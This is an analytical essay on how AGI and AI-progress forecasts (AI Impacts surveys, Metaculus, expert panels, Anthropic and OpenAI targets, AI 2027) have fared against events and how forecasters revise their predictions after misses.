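This is hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions ask what will be feasible, so slow adoption, licensing laws and customers who prefer human staff shouldn't matter. If anything, automating all occupations should come first, because some tasks, such as hobbies and housework done for oneself, aren't part of any occupation.

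AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves by giving both dates, and the two groups should have held similar views. Before giving a date for full automation, people in the occupations group gave dates for particular jobs, including AI researcher, and considered which job would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them more aware of what could delay full automation. People who were asked the HLMI question did no such exercise, and "every task" may have made them think of the sort of task that researchers usually test.

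The answers differ much less for early arrival. In 2023, respondents gave a 10 percent chance to HLMI by 2027 and to the automation of all occupations by 2037, a difference of ten years. The wording therefore has the most effect on the distant part of the forecast, where people have the least evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued in *AI Impacts Survey* that the respondents can't have thought their answers through. Together, the answers describe a world in which machines do everything better than people, including AI research, yet remain unable to do some human jobs for generations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap between these forecasts is so large, though they think the definitions and wording explain part of it.

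The inconsistency weakens any claim that AI researchers collectively expect human-level AI in a particular year, because the same survey can be quoted for either 2042 or 2098. The direction of change is better supported, since both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Before that, the occupations date had moved later, from about 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, while the HLMI date hardly changed.

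### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and change it at any time. For a question about when something will happen, each user gives a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines these into a community forecast. Its two best-known AGI questions date from 2020. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced, and the other is about when the first general AI system, which must pass a harder test, will be announced.

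Both forecasts moved sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus dates went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the question required robotics. The dates in AI Impacts' surveys moved much less over the same period, although survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters were watching the same new models.

The community's median date for weakly general AI has since moved later. It was April 2027 in August 2025 and August 2028 by late July 2026, a delay of 16 months in 11 months. The forecast for the harder question has moved both earlier and later. In 2025 it was five years away, or about 2030, but by July 2026 the median was October 2032.

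Waiting alone could explain the whole 16-month delay, even if forecasters had not been carried away. If the yearly chance were constant, the median would have stayed 20 months away and moved to March 2028. The other five months need not have come from bad news. In August 2025, the community might have put a 25 percent chance on the event happening in the next 11 months and a 37.5 percent chance on it happening after August 2028, which would be ordinary for a forecast with a long tail. After 11 months without the event, half of the remaining 75 percent would lie beyond August 2028, making that the new median.

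The passage of time can't explain the earlier drop from 50 years to five, since time without AGI moves medians later. In 2022 and 2023, Metaculus users must have changed their views of AI progress, or the mix of users must have changed. An impressive new model can attract people who already expect AGI soon. The site also gives recent forecasts more weight, so active newcomers can affect the community's median more than users who haven't updated their forecasts in years.

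### What would count as general AI

Metaculus needs rules that a moderator can apply, and the rules for these questions are a product of 2020. To count as weakly general, a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former competition for chatbots;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
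- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In 2020 this combination of language, reasoning and learning tests looked sensible. The mathematics and pronoun tests have since become easy for leading models. But developers train those models on enormous collections of web text, which probably contain many more than ten SAT exams, so a model could excel at mathematics and still break the limit on SAT exams in its training data. Someone would also have to teach the same system an old video game and document how long it had played, which has little commercial value.

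The forecast date is therefore partly a guess about whether anyone will run the tests and how strictly a moderator will read the rules. If users decided in early 2026 that no company was likely to stage the demonstration, the median could move later even if AI were improving faster than expected. It could also move earlier if an enthusiast announced an attempt. The question can resolve long before most people would say AGI exists, since none of the four tests requires a system to do a job.

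The harder question comes closer to AGI as other forecasters define it, but it also tests physical skill. The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, score highly on a wide-ranging exam and a set of programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. An AI that could do every desk job would not qualify if no robot could follow its directions well enough to build the car. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so their dates could be several years earlier than October 2032 even if the forecasters agree on how fast AI will improve at those tasks.

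The way Metaculus rewards forecasters may instead push its AGI dates too early. Hoga and Lehmann's evidence suggests that its users overstate the chance of events that can be confirmed early, and AGI is such an event. Nobody knows how large the error is for a question that may stay open for decades, but it would make the dates likely to slip somewhat even without disappointing news.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

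The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to providing the data needed to test how forecasters revise their predictions, because it surveys the same experts and superforecasters about AI in repeated rounds. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

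Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 makes these dates earlier than an ordinary median. If there is an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and half of that probability falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8). That would happen around 2062 if the later half of the conditional distribution were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100. The overall median is probably earlier than 2062, since most people put less weight on each later decade, but quoting 2050 beside AI Impacts' 2042 still makes the two groups look closer than they are.

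AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date than the panel, even though HLMI includes every physical task and so should be harder to achieve than AGI as the panel defines it. The panel does, however, set a higher standard of professional skill. AI Impacts' respondents also answered more than a year before the panel. Different people and different wording probably account for most of the gap. It would be wrong to place the two dates on one chart and conclude that experts became more sceptical between 2024 and 2026.

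The institute also asks panelists to predict what the panel will agree on, not directly what AI will do. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues won't accept that it has arrived until 2045 should give the later date. The institute itself once overlooked this distinction. In an earlier round, it asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 percent of the panel to misjudge it, would have given the same answer. After a critic objected, the institute restored the original wording.

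Experts have mostly underestimated progress on questions with shorter deadlines. Todd examined an 18-month period and concluded that a forecaster would have done well by expecting what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than those leaders do. This is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it is little evidence of how long the hardest occupations will take to automate.

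A panel is useful for studying bias because it can compare each person's answer with their previous one. The group median can hide these changes. If half the panelists moved their dates five years earlier and half moved them five years later, the median might not move. The median would also move earlier if panelists with late dates stopped answering, even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times removes that error, as long as they aren't unusually quick or slow to change their views.

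### Which of these series can be tested

Of these series, only AI Impacts' HLMI date has always moved earlier, and it has changed only three times. Three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this would be no evidence of bias even if the same people had answered every survey. In fact the respondents differ, because AI Impacts sends out new invitations each time. Some people have surely taken part more than once, but the combined dates don't track them individually. The series can show that opinion in the field has moved, but not whether any researcher revised too slowly.

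AI Impacts could test, at little expense, whether its forecasts shift because people change their minds or because different people answer, by inviting a random sample of previous respondents to every new survey. This would be more informative than adding another thousand new respondents. Suppose the average forecast moved from 2047 in one survey to 2042 in the next. If 300 people who took both surveys moved by the same five years, changed minds would explain the shift. If their average stayed at 2047, the shift would come from who answered.

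Metaculus has a much longer record, because users can change their forecasts every day. Researchers could use the community's full distributions to track the probability it gave to AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. They could then apply Augenblick and Rabin's movement test without the drift that affects medians. But a single question would probably provide far too little movement for that test, and any result would describe a changing crowd rather than its individual members.

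The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids the problem of changing membership, but it needs many more rounds. Recruiting more people would add little evidence, because members read the same news and tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction. The institute would do better to ask the same people the same question for years, each time collecting both their median date for AGI and their probability of AGI by a fixed date.

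## Predictions that came due, and what forecasters did next

Forecasts of AGI may stay open for decades, but many narrower forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. Professional forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what an AI system can do, while people who named a year for AGI, or for something close to it, have mostly expected too much progress. A forecaster who learns from results that came early but blames bad luck for those that came late will keep moving towards earlier dates.

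### A contest on mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. Forecasters entered probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether a result fell inside the range they thought likely.

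The best score on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, was then 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level, they expected 57.1 percent and the best system scored about 68 percent. Both results were in the far tail of the forecast. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected. Only resistance to images doctored to fool the system improved slightly more slowly than they expected.

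The record MATH score, 50.3 percent, came out on the day the question closed. Until then the best score was about 7 percent, so with a deadline one day earlier the same forecasters would have slightly overestimated progress. But the timing doesn't explain why their longer-range forecasts were too slow. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent only by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly fast at the time. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the new score was around the 75th percentile of its distribution for 2026.

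One commenter pointed to a base rate that forecasters could have used. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the paper that introduced the test. A low score on a benchmark that few people have tried is weak evidence that the next score will be low.

Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, wrote in the comments that his MATH prediction was "quite poor". He added that Hypermind's interface had stopped him from entering a wide enough distribution. Even without that limit, he gave a 90 percent chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile. He gave a 40 percent chance that a wider distribution would have included the MMLU result.

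Steinhardt then registered forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th, according to his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but missed MMLU badly for a second time. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already have scored 74.2. He had said so publicly weeks before their forecasts closed.

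Sarma and colleagues say machine-learning researchers improved more than superforecasters in the second year. The evidence for this is thin, because Steinhardt's impression of researchers in the first year came from hallway conversations, while the second-year forecasts were formal, carried a small reward for accuracy, and came from people confident enough to register them. Steinhardt also acknowledged that his own success rested on two results. To check whether it was luck, he reviewed the reasons he had published with his forecasts. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

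### The tournament and the expert panel

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

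| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the full set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If they count as one outcome, the experts' average probability of 24.6 percent is only about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 9.7 percent.

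The tournament collected forecasts at two stages, so it also shows how forecasters responded to a surprise. At the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Then the 50.3 percent result came out. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their forecasts, but not by enough, as the 9.3 percent in the table shows.

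The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well. The experts' better AI scores may therefore reflect optimism as much as knowledge.

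The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel underestimated AI again. Its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. As with MATH, the starting score was low and the experts expected a steady climb. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have greater effects than it had predicted nine months earlier.

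Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. The large underestimates came later and mostly concern language models. A forecaster who corrected for past errors in 2021 might have predicted slower progress just before MATH scores jumped.

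### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and came largely from the site's newsletter and its followers on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
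|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
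| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were much more accurate about benchmarks than the tournament's participants were. They underestimated revenue most, which was almost double their forecast. The starting figure misled them somewhat, because it included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Epoch puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

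The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50 percent. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Many AI forecasts depend on criteria that companies set and can change before the deadline.

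People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. In the tournament, too, there was no significant link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Good scores on a one-year survey are therefore little help in choosing between a forecast of AGI in 2030 and one of AGI in 2045.

### Should the SWE-bench forecast have changed anyone's mind?

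SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in the survey on which AI clearly fell short of the forecast. Epoch thinks the forecasters had sound reasons to expect 88 percent and finds the lower result slightly puzzling. It rejects the idea that faulty questions held scores down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and the many models Epoch had tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems. It suggests that the result may have been chance and concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't "update much from overshooting".

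How much a forecaster should update depends on what the rival views predicted. Suppose a forecaster considers two views of AI progress equally likely: a fast view, which predicts a benchmark score of 88 percent, and a slow view, which predicts 78 percent, each with a standard deviation of six points. A score of 80.9 percent is 0.56 times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one, so this one result should substantially lower the forecaster's probability for the fast view, from 50 to 36 percent.

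Faulty questions would change this calculation, and later evidence suggests that there were more of them than Epoch thought. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that failed those problems and solved all the others would score 83.6 percent. Some models had, between them, passed a larger share than that, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass faulty tests. If the faults lower the fast view's prediction to 82 percent, a result of 80.9 percent favours the fast view very slightly. Faulty questions are therefore the best reason for Epoch's conclusion that it should not update, although Epoch rejected that explanation.

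Epoch also treats the other large miss unevenly. It attributes the underestimate on Cybench to mistakes in reasoning, saying that some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others assumed companies would hide high scores on a hacking test. The Cybench miss was larger, at 20 points against 7, so it deserved more attention. But if chance can explain a score below the forecast, it can also explain part of a score above it. Across all five benchmarks, two results were well above the forecast, two were almost exactly on it and one was below. A forecaster who weighted them equally would have moved slightly towards faster progress.

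### Years named for AGI

Public claims about AGI have a much worse record. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded twelve claims about 2025 made over the previous three years. Nine were wrong because AI achieved less than predicted. One was partly right, and one of Taylor's own was wrong because she had underestimated language models. The only fully correct claim came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, who said that no single system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

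Taylor, who gave the verdicts in the table, warns that people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to expect the most from AI, so nine in twelve isn't a base rate for AI forecasters in general. But the claims do show what some of the people who made them did next.

| Claim about 2025 | Verdict | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | Mostly false | Moved to 2026 |
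| Victor Taelin, a programmer: AI will prove theorems as well as he does | False | Predicted AGI in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code by September | False in the relevant sense | Said in 2026 that AI writes most code at major AI companies |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem | False | None listed |
| Jessica Taylor: AI will still fail some word puzzles that are easy for people | False | Conceded |

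Before his first deadline had passed, Musk became less confident about 2025 and certain about 2026. During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence "may happen this year", and that otherwise it would come "next year for sure". Someone whose first date is slipping has learned that progress is slower than they expected, which is a reason to be less sure of the next date too. Taelin did lower his confidence. He had offered to bet up to $100,000 on his first date, but called AGI in 2026 only "more likely than not".

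McLau's claim is the easiest to defend, because a single miss at a stated 60 percent is no evidence of poor calibration. The others used words such as "probably", so people can disagree about how wrong they were.

Whether Amodei's claim came true depends heavily on the measure. AI companies can count the lines of code that AI writes, but Taylor considers this metric irrelevant because it doesn't measure well how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic put the AI share of its merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models had gone on to write most of the code at major AI companies. This claim is weaker than his original one and covers fewer programmers.

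### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Later that year, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to turn this into a forecast that someone could check in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

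The prediction's wording varied a good deal. Amodei had written in his original essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The company wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in the document it submitted, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote there that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt thought implied perhaps an 80 percent chance by January 2029. He settled on 50 percent for early 2027 as a working interpretation.

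He then worked out what the systems would have to be able to do:

- carry out AI research with practically no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would;
- do practically all the remote scientific research and development at any one company in most relevant fields;
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once, for lack of computing power.

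If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will count the prediction as false. He gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress much faster than existing trends suggested. He also expected delays between automating engineering and automating everything else.

If powerful AI arrives on time, that will be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's forecast than a failure to arrive would be for Greenblatt's. Arrival on time is about eight times as likely under Anthropic's 50 percent forecast as under Greenblatt's 6 percent one, while failure is only about 1.9 times as likely under Greenblatt's forecast as under Anthropic's. Greenblatt accepts that one failed 50 percent forecast shouldn't change minds very much, but thinks its supporters should still say openly that it failed.

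To get evidence sooner, Greenblatt sketched what 2026 would look like if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. He compressed the schedule in *AI 2027* to about 60 percent of its length.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI help | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
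| December 2026 | – | Practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Practically all AI research |

His own forecast for December 2026 was roughly the first row, with a speed-up of 1.75. He also wrote down how he would revise his timelines. If 2026 went as he expected, they would get slightly longer. If AI kept to the fast schedule through June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 to perhaps 15 percent and move his median to the start of 2031. If progress fell between the two, he would move his forecast earlier, and Anthropic should move its forecast later.

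These commitments are consistent with the martingale property, because the less likely, faster outcomes would shorten his timelines by more than the expected outcome would lengthen them. Since 6 is 40 percent of 15, he couldn't consistently have given the fast schedule more than a 40 percent chance of lasting through June.

By mid-2026 progress was probably between the two forecasts. Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was 2, and that Greenblatt privately put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7. Engineering is the part of research that AI speeds up most, so the engineering uplift had probably passed 1.75 well before December. Greenblatt had also calculated that, on METR's trend, the 50 percent time horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported in May that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at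 least 16 hours.

Other estimates are either closer to the fast schedule or far below Greenblatt's. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees reported an average speed-up of 4, which is ahead of the June checkpoint, but they were giving impressions of their own productivity. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. These estimates vary too much to settle the matter, even though Greenblatt defined his checkpoints carefully.

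In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, continued "for only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the new range begins at about the time Greenblatt will judge the old one. Whether this is a revision depends on the earlier statement used for comparison. It is later than Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027", but it fits Amodei's 2025 statement that such systems were quite likely within two to three years. A forecaster who has published several versions of a date can later defend whichever turns out best. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noticed that Anthropic's date had grown firmer and then disappeared from its posts for a while.

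### OpenAI declares a target met

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

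OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured the result and announced it. It also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in which an agent worked for four to eight hours. A sceptic can reasonably say that an intern who needs help with most half-day jobs can't be trusted with one that takes several days. OpenAI can reply that its definition allows for human direction, as a human intern's job would.

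A target is also different from a forecast, because OpenAI can put more people and computing power into a goal that is falling behind, or train a system on the tasks it will use to measure success. Meeting the goal on time shows that the company could plan a year ahead, which is relevant to its target for 2028. It would be better evidence if an outside group had set the tasks in 2025 and run the test.

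*Hurtling through 2026* shows how an individual can grade forecasts more strictly. Its author had listed in advance what AI might do in mathematics that year, from easier feats to harder ones. One of the easier feats was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems did so with perfect scores. A harder one was writing a publishable research paper from scratch. By then, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but other people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper. The author marked that prediction ambiguous instead of claiming a success.

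### How experts defend a failed prediction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied these reactions long before the current AI forecasts. From the 1980s he collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he returned to many of them once the outcome was clear. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes seven ways in which they explained a failure without giving up the view behind it:

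- The prediction depended on a condition that never came about.
- An outside shock upset a sound prediction.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- It will still happen, only later.
- Nobody can predict such things, so the failure means little.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- Something improbable happened, as it sometimes does.

For example, experts who had expected the Communist Party to stay in control of the Soviet Union argued that the attempted coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Any of these defences may be true in a particular case. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose predictions had failed accepted them much more readily than experts whose predictions had come true. Someone who was right could equally say that the event nearly didn't happen, but people seldom do.

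Tetlock also asked some experts beforehand how much they would change their minds if a rival view turned out to be correct. When it did, they usually changed their minds much less than they had said they would. Experts who explained most events by one big idea resisted more than those who drew on several. Some experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Greenblatt's written commitments guard against both problems, since anyone can compare them with what he says later.

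When an AGI prediction fails, the natural defence is that only the timing was wrong, and Musk and Taelin both moved their dates by a year. This defence is weak when the date was the main content of the prediction. One miss is little evidence of a bad estimate, because even if AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving each year, it would fail to arrive in a given year 40 percent of the time. But the chance of four such years in a row would be less than 3 percent, so a forecaster who has wrongly said "probably next year" four times should accept that their estimate was too high.

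Amodei's June statement applies only if scaling continues. Stating that condition in advance is fairer than adding it after a failure, but it helps only if people can agree on whether scaling did continue. Otherwise, people could treat a disappointing year as the end of scaling, and the forecast could never fail.

People who worry about the dangers of AI have a good version of the "right mistake" defence, since it is worse to prepare too late than too early. This is a reason to act on small probabilities. Greenblatt, for example, calls even a 6 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027 very concerning. But the defence doesn't justify stating a higher probability than one believes.

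Sceptics can use the same defences. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal can say that something improbable happened, and events with that probability do happen about one time in 43. But the result is about 22 times as likely on a forecast of 50 percent, so they should become much less confident in the view behind their forecast. Sceptics can also say that the Olympiad was never a good measure of intelligence, but this is convincing only if they said so before AI won the medal.

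### Good news and bad news

Forecasters' hopes may also affect how they respond to evidence. Economists have tested whether people give good news more weight than equally informative bad news. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, notes that people responded more strongly to good news in some experiments, more strongly to bad news in others, and equally to both in still others. Much of the evidence for a stronger response to good news comes from people's beliefs about themselves, such as how their intelligence compares with other people's.

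Barron's experiment asked participants to judge which of two states was true, a question that had nothing to do with themselves. He told them the starting probability, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and then gave them a series of clues that were more often right than wrong. After each clue they stated their new probability. Some participants would receive the same amount in either state, while others would get a larger bonus in one of the states, so a clue pointing to it was good news. Barron could therefore compare people who had the same starting probability and equally strong clues but different financial stakes.

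He measured the response in log-odds:

new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + γ × strength of the clue

The strength is positive if a clue favours the state in question and negative if it counts against it. δ and γ are both 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Barron estimated γ separately for good and bad news, so a person biased towards good news has a higher γ for good news than for bad.

Even a moderate bias like this would have a large effect over time. Suppose a forecaster hopes that AGI will arrive by 2030 and starts at 50 percent. Good reports should double the odds and bad ones should halve them, but the forecaster has a γ of 1.3 for good news and 0.7 for bad. One report of each kind should leave the forecast at 50 percent, but it rises to 60. After five of each, it reaches 89 percent.

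Barron found no such bias. On average, his participants stayed close to Bayes' rule whether or not they had a bonus at stake. Individuals varied a lot, but he found no sizeable group that consistently favoured good news or bad. This is somewhat reassuring about forecasters who only stand to gain money from fast or slow progress. It applies less to people who have staked their reputation on a date, because their beliefs about AI are partly beliefs about their own judgment.

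It is also hard to say which news is good for an AI forecaster. An investor in AI companies may welcome a powerful new model. Someone who expects AGI soon and fears that it will kill everyone may dread the same model, yet feel vindicated. A sceptic may be relieved when a benchmark score disappoints, both for the world's sake and because it supports their own view. Two forecasters with the same bias towards good news could therefore revise their dates in opposite directions, so anyone testing for that bias would first have to find out what each forecaster hopes to see.

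## How the AI 2027 scenario has been graded against events

*AI 2027* gives critics far more to check than the sentence or two in most AGI predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues' stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they made the scenario as concrete and quantitative as they could. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. AI had improved in the meantime, but they had also changed which predictions they graded.

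### Turning a late result into a later date

In the method Lifland and Kokotajlo describe, a forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it or going in an entirely different direction. If events are roughly following it, the forecaster estimates how fast, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match.

For each quantitative prediction, the authors estimate a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For example, AI company valuations in the scenario reach $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the authors gave this prediction a pace multiplier of 44 percent.

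They then average the multipliers within each category of prediction and combine the categories into an overall pace. Dividing the scenario's schedule by that pace gives the new dates:

real months since publication = scenario months since publication / pace multiplier

The final acceleration in AI 2027 begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Gradings have produced several figures for the pace of real events relative to the scenario, and each implies a different date for the start of that acceleration.

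| Pace | Origin of the figure | Months from publication | Real date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average by category, February | 36 | Spring 2028 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February | 32 | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions, February | 28 | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February | 25 | May 2027 |
| 0.90 | Top of the range, August | 23 | March 2027 |

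The same division lengthens the acceleration, which takes up 2027 in the scenario. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff at AI companies to grow more slowly than before. Including this slowdown in their forecasting model moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The score at the end of 2025

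The February grading covered events up to the end of 2025, so it left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released in early 2026. The AI Futures Project told a reader that including them probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

| Subject | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
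| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Growth in computing power | – | Mostly on pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | – | Well behind |

SWE-bench was the clearest miss on a public benchmark, with a best score of 74.5 percent against a forecast of 85 percent. The AI Futures Project noted that respondents to AI Digest's survey had also expected too much, which suggests that the mistake wasn't peculiar to AI 2027. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was a joint project with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the comparison doesn't come from an outside grader. The faulty tests that OpenAI found later that month make 85 percent look like an unfair target, but they can't explain why the best score was so low.

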